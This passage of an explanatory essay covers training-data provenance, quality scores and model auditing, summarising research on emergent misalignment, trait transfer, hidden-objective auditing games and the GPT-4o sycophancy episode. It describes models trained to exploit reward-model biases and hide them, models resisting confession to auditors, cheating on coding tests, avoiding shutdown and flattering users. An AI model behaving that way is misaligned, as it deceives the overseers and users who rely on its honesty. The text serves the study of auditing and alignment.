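1. Find a string of numerical inputs that, in place of a system prompt, makes the model best predict the dataset.
2. Ask the model to put that string into words, one sentence at a time.
3. Keep the sentences that best help the model predict the dataset.

SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It also worked on data that had failed to change a student, and on data mixed with unrelated numbers whenever the mixture still changed a student. It was much less reliable when the researchers had created the teacher's preference by altering its internal activity instead of giving it an instruction.

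A developer could run SALVE before training, but in these number experiments the model that read the data had also generated it. An auditor would therefore need a provenance record to know which model to use.

Provenance is the only dimension that would raise any suspicion about the cat data. A record that named only the generating model would give an auditor a reason to test the student, but it would be identical for the two datasets, because both came from Qwen2.5-7B. To tell the datasets apart, the auditor would also need the teacher's instructions.

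### The EU template's fields

The synthetic data section of the EU's template for public summaries requires a provider to say whether it trained its model on the outputs of another AI model, and whether those outputs were text, images or something else. If the other model is on the market, the provider must name it and link to its summary if there is one. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, the provider must give "information". This must include a general description of their training data if the provider knows it and the description is needed either for people to exercise their rights or to stop providers from evading the other sections.

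The section covers distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, and feedback from AI models during reinforcement learning, so it would apply to the teachers that only scored their students' answers in the study by Askin and colleagues. Another field is for the name of any model already on the EU market that the provider modified to make the new one. From these answers together, an auditor could learn that a student and its teacher came from the same model, which is when transfer through text is strongest.

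The European Commission was concerned more with competition than with how models behave. It wanted companies to be able to find out whether others had used their models for distillation, and customers to avoid being locked in to one supplier. This probably explains why the template doesn't cover how the teacher model behaved, what instructions it had, or how the provider filtered its output. According to slides by the AI Office (2025), rightsholders and campaign groups had asked for "data-cleaning standards" for synthetic data as well as information about the model. The template's synthetic-data section covers the model but not the standards.

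The synthetic-data section also has two large exceptions. If synthetic data comes in a public dataset, the provider reports it with the other public datasets instead. For a large public dataset, the provider usually has to give only a name and a link, so the reader must find out elsewhere which model wrote the text. The section also excludes the use of AI models to clean or enrich data.

The second exception may matter because a model can pass on a trait by choosing data that others wrote. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues told a small model to be sycophantic or malicious, then had it select 25,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better, from an existing collection of 740,000 pairs. Training on the selected pairs strengthened the intended trait in all five models tested, including four unrelated to the one that made the selection. A truthful record of who wrote each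 answer would have contained no sign of this. For large public datasets, the template asks providers to describe their general approach to selecting part of the data, but "we used a model to pick high-quality examples" would probably be an acceptable answer.

The form's score depends little on what an auditor needs, as SmolLM3's summary shows. The summary lost its usefulness points for synthetic data because an answer was in the wrong field, even though readers could still learn which models had generated the data. A provider that named a teacher model with bad behavior in the right field would lose no points.

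### What a lineage record would need

A lineage record would trace synthetic data back through the models that produced it, much as database provenance traces a result to its source rows.

| Entry | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the teacher, and the model it started from | transfer through text is strongest between copies of one model |
| The student's starting point | the teacher's is of little use without it |
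| The teacher's instructions and earlier fine-tuning | two datasets from the same model can have very different effects |
| Whether the teacher wrote, scored or selected the data | all three can pass on a trait |
| The teacher's test results, with the system prompt used | a fault in the teacher is something to look for in the student |

A teacher model's test results would be particularly useful for deciding where to look for misbehaviour in its students. Askin and colleagues found that students tended to misbehave on the same kinds of task as their teachers, such as giving advice or summarising. The training data had more effect on how much of the misbehaviour students acquired than on which tasks it appeared in.

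But testing a teacher for a trait isn't enough to predict how much of it the teacher will pass on. Tang and colleagues taught several teachers to prefer bears, using documents that stated the preference at the beginning or the end. The teachers were about equally biased, but those trained on documents that stated it at the beginning passed on much less of the bias. Tang and colleagues conclude that predicting what a teacher will pass on requires examining its training data too. That data may include the output of earlier teachers, and each of those teachers needs its own record.

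The EU's links from one summary to another could start such a chain. The chain would stop at the first model without a summary, which might be an older model that doesn't need one yet or a model that a company has used only internally. Companies know a good deal about their internal models, so for those the missing information exists but isn't public.

For web text, the information often doesn't exist. Someone may post a model-written product review or forum answer without saying so. Software that detects AI-written text could flag the page, but the developer would still not know what instructions the model had, and probably not which model it was. The developer of a web corpus could therefore leave most of the table blank without hiding anything.

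The risk from web text is probably smaller, at least for accidental transfer. Developers usually pretrain a new model from random values, so it doesn't share a starting point with the models that wrote the web pages. Those pages also come from many models with different instructions, and Hu and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data weakened the transfer. This is a guess, because these experiments used fine-tuning or distillation instead of pretraining on the web. Still, it makes sense to begin lineage records with fine-tuning and distillation, where the developer chooses the teachers and can record how it used them.

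## Flaws and gaps put into training data on purpose

A quality score could hardly have caught the preference for cats, because it was invisible in the numbers. Researchers have also made changes to training data that anyone could see and score. They have fine-tuned models on faulty code, added abusive forum posts to one pretraining corpus, and deleted text about dangerous biology from another. If data that scored better on the quality dimensions produced better behaviour, the faulty code, the abusive posts and the deletions, which left the corpus less complete, should all have made the models behave worse.

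### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an experiment they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with programming and gets code with a security hole. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the replies contained no warning or comment.

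Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some recommended taking expired medicines to relieve boredom, hiring a hitman to deal with a husband, or letting AI enslave humanity. This spread of harmful behaviour from one narrow fault to many unrelated subjects is called emergent misalignment.

To measure misalignment, Betley and colleagues asked eight open questions many times and had GPT-4o grade the answers for harm. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, up from 0% before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers chose the questions to bring out misaligned answers, so ordinary users would presumably see fewer.

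*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports that training on wrong advice caused stronger misalignment than training on insecure code. The advice covered eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, and subtle errors are also harder to find when checking data.

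Wang and colleagues also produced the effect without putting any wrong answers in the data. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, with a grader instructed to reward inaccurate replies.

### The same code for a security class

A control experiment gives the most useful result for judging the dimensions. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The broad misalignment then largely disappeared on the standard questions. Their explanation is that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply as well as on what the replies contain.

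An evaluator who scored only the code would have given both datasets the same score for correctness. A more careful evaluator who compared each reply with its request would give them very different scores, because insecure code is a correct answer for a teacher who asks for it but a wrong one for a customer who wants a working program.

This stricter definition works in some other cases. Models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned to obey harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned, and the replies in that data matched the requests. But the definition fails for a dataset of 14,927 number sequences that GPT-4o wrote under an instruction to be evil. The sequences often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Continuing a list with 666 isn't an error, yet models trained on the sequences gave misaligned answers, mainly when the questions had the same format as the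 training data.

The classroom version also turned out to cause some misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with test questions worded as if the user were preparing material for a class. GPT-4.1's rate of misaligned answers rose from near zero to 7.1%. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the insecure code was responsible. GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3%.

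Developers can use the classroom effect deliberately. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added explicit requests for an unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, and the models learned less of that behaviour while still learning the intended skill. A separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reduced unwanted side effects by adding a single system prompt to the training data. A reader checking such a dataset might conclude that the data was very poor after finding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" at the top of every example.

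Dubiński and colleagues used that exact sentence with the insecure code. The finished model could still give misaligned answers under innocent system prompts, such as one telling it to be a truth-seeking AI. An inoculated dataset is safer than the same data without the sentence, but an auditor would need to see the sentence to know which prompts to test.

### Why a narrow fault spreads

The leading explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining and that faulty examples strengthen the bad ones. Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Their method was:

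1. Measure how active each of 2.1 million features is on a set of test questions, before and after fine-tuning on faulty data.
2. Take the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
3. Turn each feature up in the original model and see whether the model starts to misbehave.
4. Turn the most effective ones down in the misaligned models and see whether they stop.
5. Read the pretraining text that activates those features most strongly.

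The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Several other features responded to sarcasm. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to hand over insecure code without a warning, so training can easily fit the examples by making the model more like a villain. This would also explain the model's answers about husbands and world government. The explanation fits the classroom control too, because a helpful assistant would write insecure code for a teacher.

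Other experiments support this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity before fine-tuning it. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) accepts that fine-tuning on harmful data shifts the balance between characters, but argues that it also disrupts how the model represents characters in general.

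Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text linked to persona features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the stories didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. The same content can therefore have different effects depending on its form, which a list of topics or sources wouldn't show an auditor.

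The starting model matters too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would later get misaligned answers. Documentation of the fine-tuning data alone would leave out the starting model's influence.

Some researchers doubt that the effect is as robust as it seems. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first appeared to correct misaligned models almost immediately. When the researchers removed a superficial difference between the datasets, the models could again be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour. They suspect that some reported results reflect quirks of the datasets and tests. This is a good reason to distrust exact percentages. But several groups have reproduced the basic effect in different models with different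 data, so it is unlikely to be just a quirk of one dataset.

### How much bad data is too much

Correctness is usually given as a percentage, but the percentage that should cause concern can differ between datasets. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in datasets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it took 75%. A correctness score of 75% would therefore have been a warning for the health dataset but not for the code dataset.

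The threshold also depends on the rest of the data. Wang and colleagues used secure code for the remainder. When Dubiński and colleagues used ordinary helpful conversations instead, GPT-4o's misalignment on standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the examples were insecure code.

Mixing good data with bad can confine a model's bad behaviour to certain kinds of prompts, where a standard test wouldn't find it. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a system prompt told it to put its answers in a code template. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. That model behaved well on ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

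Training on good data afterwards has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues needed only 120 examples of secure code to reduce a misaligned GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1% on their test. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 helpful conversations, but their model still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when the code template was present, although the average rate was only 0.41%.

An auditor who knew that the fine-tuning data included fish recipes could at least ask about fishing. They might think to do so after reading a description of the dataset, but not after seeing only the percentage of correct recipes.

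### Toxic text that made a model easier to clean up

Developers routinely remove abusive text from pretraining data, on the assumption that a model will imitate it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether this helps once later training is taken into account. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered web corpus, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan share rose from 0% to 25% of the corpus in steps of 5%, which increased the total size from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They did two training runs on each mixture.

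They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and measured the results on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. The table compares the clean corpus with the 10% mixture. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

| Later step | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
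| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model before any later step, but less toxic after each later step in the table, though only slightly after ordinary fine-tuning. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the clean model.

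Li and colleagues think the abuse helped the model form a clearer concept of toxicity. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as

entanglement of *i* = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*|

where *vᵢ* is a direction of length 1. It is 0 if a concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. When the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for something harmless, pushing the model away from toxicity damages the harmless ability too.

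In a tiny network that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions, the highest entanglement can't be less than √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43, and the common features averaged about 0.8. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled, but its entanglement fell toward theirs as the network saw more examples of it. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, after training with 25% 4chan data.

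The benefit of strong steering is smaller than it appears in the table, because steering also harms the model's general ability to predict text, and it harmed the 4chan model more. It is fairer to compare settings that do about equal harm. Medium steering of the 4chan model gives 8.2 on ToxiGen, far better than the 19.8 from strong steering of the clean model. On Real Toxicity Prompts it gives 14.3, slightly worse than the clean model's 13.3. The results of training on pairs of answers are better evidence, since this training improved the 4chan model much more than the clean model on both tests, with almost the same harm to text prediction.

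Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts designed to extract harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded in 92 of 200 attempts (46%) on the clean model and 77 of 200 (38.5%) on the 4chan model, a difference that might be due to chance.

The main limit is scale, since frontier models' corpora are hundreds of times larger than these. Nobody knows whether the best share of toxic text would still be near 10% at that scale, and Li and colleagues tell developers to find the right share by experiment. They also studied only toxicity, which is fairly easy to recognise in a sentence.

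### Deleting dangerous biology

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, training on bad text made a behaviour easier to control. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that lacked certain knowledge altogether. They focused on models that anyone can download, because whoever has the model can remove its safeguards by training it further.

Their filter had two stages:

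1. A program looked for 6,178 technical terms, which another model had extracted from papers on risky areas of biology. It passed any document with fewer than two of them.
2. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, read the rest and decided which to delete.

The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted everything the word list caught. That was 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining corpus, or about 35 million out of 410 million. Many were harmless. In one test, the word list caught 98% of the documents on the dangerous subjects, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about those subjects. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

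O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. The final training stage used 50 billion of these tokens and included more scientific and instructional text. To train all the models on the same number of tokens, the researchers repeated some of the documents that passed the filter to replace those it removed.

| Filter | Dangerous biology, choosing from a list | Dangerous biology, no list shown | General tests, average |
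|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | not applicable |

When the model couldn't see the possible answers, filtering reduced its score to the level of guessing. It did better when given a list of answers, perhaps because a model can rule out implausible options without knowing the subject. Filtering barely lowered scores on the general tests, which covered school and university subjects, common sense and reading. Most of the rise in the last filtered model's score came from a single reading test.

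The deleted knowledge was also hard to put back into the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the deleted topics. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics, and even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid it. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the deleted topics.

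O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could easily go beyond 10,000 steps. They think good data would be harder to get, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and did well when each question came with the abstract of a paper containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. A filtered chatbot with web search could therefore look up much of what it had never learned, although a person could do the same with that search engine.

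O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the dangerous subjects to confuse the model further. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the documents taught the models enough about the general subject to guess better.

### What an auditor could predict from the filter

This is the strongest evidence so far that people can predict a model's behaviour from a documented processing step. An auditor who read an accurate description of the filter could have predicted, before running the model, that it would do badly on questions about the deleted subjects, do about as well as before on others, and improve sharply with a relevant paper in the prompt. A few hundred documents can create a backdoor, but knowledge of the deleted subjects probably depends on many more, so a filter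 that misses one in fifty can still work.

The prediction depends on what the filter removed and how much. "We remove harmful content" would be true of a filter that caught 98% of the relevant documents and of one that caught 10%. The record would need to give the subjects filtered, the share of documents deleted at each stage of training, and how well the filter performed on labelled examples. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

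The legally required disclosure forms don't make up for this. The EU template covers only the removal of illegal content. Virology papers are legal, so a provider could probably omit a filter that removes them from the form without losing points. California's question about data cleaning is a better fit, but OpenAI named no techniques in its answer.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to reconcile their result with that of Li and colleagues. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crimes, which don't require particular facts. This seems right for toxicity, but later work on how models act towards their developers suggests that the division is less clear-cut.

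### Choosing text to shape a model's conduct

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AI behaving badly. They trained models on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. The models were the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*. For some models, they added documents written by other models about AI systems acting well or badly in difficult situations. These documents made up about 1% of the corpus.

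Each test scenario gave the models two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The extra documents covered the situations in the article-based questions but not those in the textbook-based ones.

| Pretraining corpus | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI deleted | 31% | 22% |
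| Extra text about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering changed behaviour here, but adding good examples changed it far more. The models with extra good examples still behaved better after the usual later training. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, they chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The models with extra bad examples also chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model after later training, which fits the idea that a model with a clear concept of bad behaviour is easier to correct.

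With only two options, a model that picked at random would choose the misaligned one 50% of the time. The ordinary model's 45% may therefore mean that it had little preference either way, not that it had learned to scheme from web text. The fall to 9% is too large to explain in the same way. But choosing between two answers is very different from acting well in a real job.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes several related approaches, such as filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents and inserting safety judgements between passages of text.

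In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that such effects can be fragile. They trained models with up to 110 billion parameters to assign ships to trade routes. Before fine-tuning, they trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when this costs more. The 8,192 fine-tuning examples were ambiguous because the charter and the profit motive always favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

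They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The fine-tuning data would still have had an excellent consistency score of 98%, but the model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an auditor who read a full description of the 190 million tokens and then interviewed the model would have been badly misled about how it acted.

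### Quality scores and their effects

The table sets the changes in these experiments against what an evaluator would probably record.

| Change to the data | Quality score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code in place of secure code | correctness falls | harmful answers to unrelated questions |
| Requests changed to ask for that insecure code | correctness of the code stays the same | few harmful answers, except in contexts like the training data |
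| 4chan posts added | most content checks get worse | more toxic alone, less toxic after later steps |
| Dangerous biology deleted | completeness falls | less dangerous knowledge, general ability about the same |
| False biology added | correctness falls | no clear benefit, sometimes more dangerous knowledge |
| Invented stories about well-behaved AI added | correctness falls, if fiction counts as false | fewer misaligned choices |

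Lowering the correctness or completeness of training data can make a model better or worse. Less correct data made GPT-4o worse, but invented stories improved another model. Deleting biology text was useful because it covered a subject the developers wanted to keep out of the model. Deleting a random 8% of the corpus would have lowered completeness just as much, but probably wouldn't have made the model safer.

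A data quality researcher could reply that these results are not paradoxical, because the field has always defined quality as fitness for use. Virology papers are fit for training a model that helps to design vaccines, but unfit for training one that anyone can download and retrain. Insecure code is fit for teaching security. 4chan posts may be fit for a developer who plans to steer the model afterwards, but are certainly unfit for one who plans to release it as it is.

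The reply describes the theory fairly but doesn't justify the scores, which mostly measure conformance rather than fitness for use. Fitness for use can be judged only when somebody has specified the use, and for training data that use has to include the later stages of training as well as the finished product.

A clear statement of the use isn't always enough to judge whether a dataset is fit for it, because someone also has to know how the data will affect the model. This is fairly easy to predict for knowledge, since a model that has read nothing about a subject will probably know little about it, but much harder for conduct. A developer who wanted a polite programming assistant in 2024 would have rejected insecure code because it would make the assistant's programs unsafe, but would have had no reason to expect, without an experiment, that training on it would also make the model recommend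 hiring a hitman.

A developer could use such experiments in its documentation by writing down a prediction before training. For a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, it could state the score it expects the model to get on questions about the deleted subjects, with search switched off and no documents in the prompt, and then publish the result. An auditor could check the prediction by running the same questions on the finished model.

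## Two investigations of model behaviour: a hidden objective and a flattering chatbot

In the experiments on insecure code and dangerous biology, researchers changed the training data and then observed the model. An auditor has to work backwards from a finished model's behaviour to its cause in training. Two investigations in 2025 did this. In the first, Anthropic trained a model to have a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. In the second, OpenAI tried to explain why an update to ChatGPT had made it flatter its users.

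### Exploiting a flawed grader

Both investigations led back to how reinforcement learning grades a model's outputs. People can't grade every output, so developers usually train another model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as grades. Reward models have biases, meaning that some features of an answer raise its grade without improving the answer.

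Suppose a reward model gives a good hiking plan 7 points and a slightly worse one 6, but adds 2 points to any plan that recommends bottled water. If only the worse plan recommends it, that plan wins with 8 points, and training makes the model more likely to write plans like it. Someone who checked the hiking questions for errors would find none.

In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases of reward models and not to reveal that it was doing so, according to Google DeepMind's summary in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Four teams then audited the model without knowing its objective. Their techniques included conversations with the model, searches of its training data, and interpretability tools, which partly show a model's internal activity.

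The three teams that had samples of the training data found the objective, and the fourth team, which had none, did not. This suggests that the data mattered a lot, but a single failure is weak evidence because teams also differ in skill. The same teams could not try again with different tools because they now knew the answer.

### What interviews, interpretability and data contributed

Asking the model about its objective probably helped least, because its training had prepared it for such questions. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and published it with its training data. Their version also hid its objective from a program that tried to draw it out. As *Spilling the Beans* (2025) points out, the main weakness of interrogating a model is that it can lie.

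AI agents can play the game many times, since each new agent starts without knowing the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave their agents a chat window, interpretability tools, and a program that searches the training data by meaning rather than exact words. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to fixate on their first guess, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

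The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this. An agent can search the data for a suspected behaviour like this and may find where it came from. The exact percentages are less reliable, because Bricken and colleagues had used the same game to develop their agents.

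A newer interpretability tool has made the training data less essential. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first turns a snapshot of the original model's internal activity, *h*, into a few paragraphs of text. The second tries to rebuild the snapshot from that text alone, producing *ĥ*. Training reduces the error

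‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

so the text has to contain much of the information in the snapshot. Agents that could read these texts found the root cause of the misbehaviour in the Marks model more often than agents with other tools, and they could do so without its training data. The texts sometimes contain invented details, though usually on the right theme, so the researchers look for points that recur and check them by other means.

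An auditor who can read a model's internal activity may therefore not need the data. Outside auditors of frontier models seldom have either.

### A data fault that a consistency check could have found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used their tool on a real problem. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The texts suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found faulty examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language.

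A traditional data quality check could have caught this. Each question and each answer may have been good by itself, but the pairs were inconsistent, and a program that compared the language of each question with that of its answer would have flagged them. Of the behaviours described so far, this one has the simplest link to a quality dimension.

However, the check requires access to the data. A public summary listing English, Russian and Arabic among the model's languages would have been correct and complete, but no reader could have predicted the fault from it.

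### Fourteen behaviours and one description

A larger set of test models helps to show whether a description of the data would have been enough to find the hidden objective. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and another invents citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety.

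The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. Some models trained on 6,000 conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary. Others trained on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour, an approach inspired by Marks and colleagues. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which made 56 models in all.

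A datasheet for the flattery conversations could be identical to one for the conversations favouring Russia. Both datasets contain 6,000 conversations written by a version of Claude, and half the conversations in each used prompts from the same public collection. The two datasheets would also get the same scores, as with the two sets of numbers in the cat experiment.

The datasheets would differ only if they named the behaviour. These researchers could name it because they had chosen it, but a developer whose model has learned an unwanted behaviour by accident doesn't know what to write.

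Samples of the data are much more useful because a reader can notice something that the developer missed. Twenty random conversations from the flattery dataset would include about ten with flattery. A reader might need to see only one of the invented documents to notice the problem. Access to a sample is level 2b in the scheme by Shen and colleagues, and neither the EU nor California requires developers to give the public this access.

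This works so well partly because the behaviour appears in half the examples. A sample of a whole pretraining corpus would be far less informative, as the arithmetic for 250 planted documents showed. An auditor who can see only a few thousand items should probably ask for fine-tuning data first.

### Auditing without the data

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI agent no training data and compared how well it did with each of several tools. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour, which is a generous standard.

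| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, from many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, from many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers for it, from many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

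With the five tools that read or change internal activity, the success rate averaged about 35% over all 56 models, no better than with ordinary chat. Anthropic reports a similar result from CHIVE, a program that finds unexpected behaviour and explains it by editing prompts. Agents with tools for reading internal activity predicted the effects of those edits no better than agents that only read the conversation.

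These results seem to conflict with the success of interpretability tools on the Marks model. The kind of training may explain some of the difference. In AuditBench, such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received only the milder training against confessing. The tools made the agents slightly worse at auditing the models with the stronger training. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built is also newer and may be better.

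Two of the three best tools can work by recovering some of the training data. One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When the agent made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such users. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. It had rarely found the favouritism through ordinary chat alone.

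The form of the training data greatly affected how well the auditing tools worked. Having the model continue raw text revealed the behaviour in 86.6% of attempts on models trained on documents with the milder training against confessing. For models trained on conversations with the stronger method, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A plain entry such as "40,000 documents, no conversations" would therefore help an auditor choose a tool, though not guess the behaviour.

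Finding a clue was also easier than understanding it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The interpretability tool picked up features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Human auditors might do better, although they can also misread a clue.

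### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's flattery was unintended. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, on 24 and 25 April 2025. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model praised users too readily, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains such updates by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Each signal grades one aspect of an answer, such as whether it is correct, safe or helpful, or whether users like it. Which signals are used, and how they are weighted, shapes how the finished model behaves.

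The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

With two signals, the total reward for an answer might be

reward = (1 − *w*) × main grade + *w* × user approval

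where *w* is the weight on user approval. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer gets a main grade of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.5, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Once the weight passes one third, training favours flattery. The question, both answers and the grades on each signal stay the same, so a description of that data would not change.

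OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data, and OpenAI thinks each of these may have contributed. It published no results from versions trained without one of the changes, which would have been the best evidence. Still, the explanation is plausible because the new signal directly rewarded answers that users liked.

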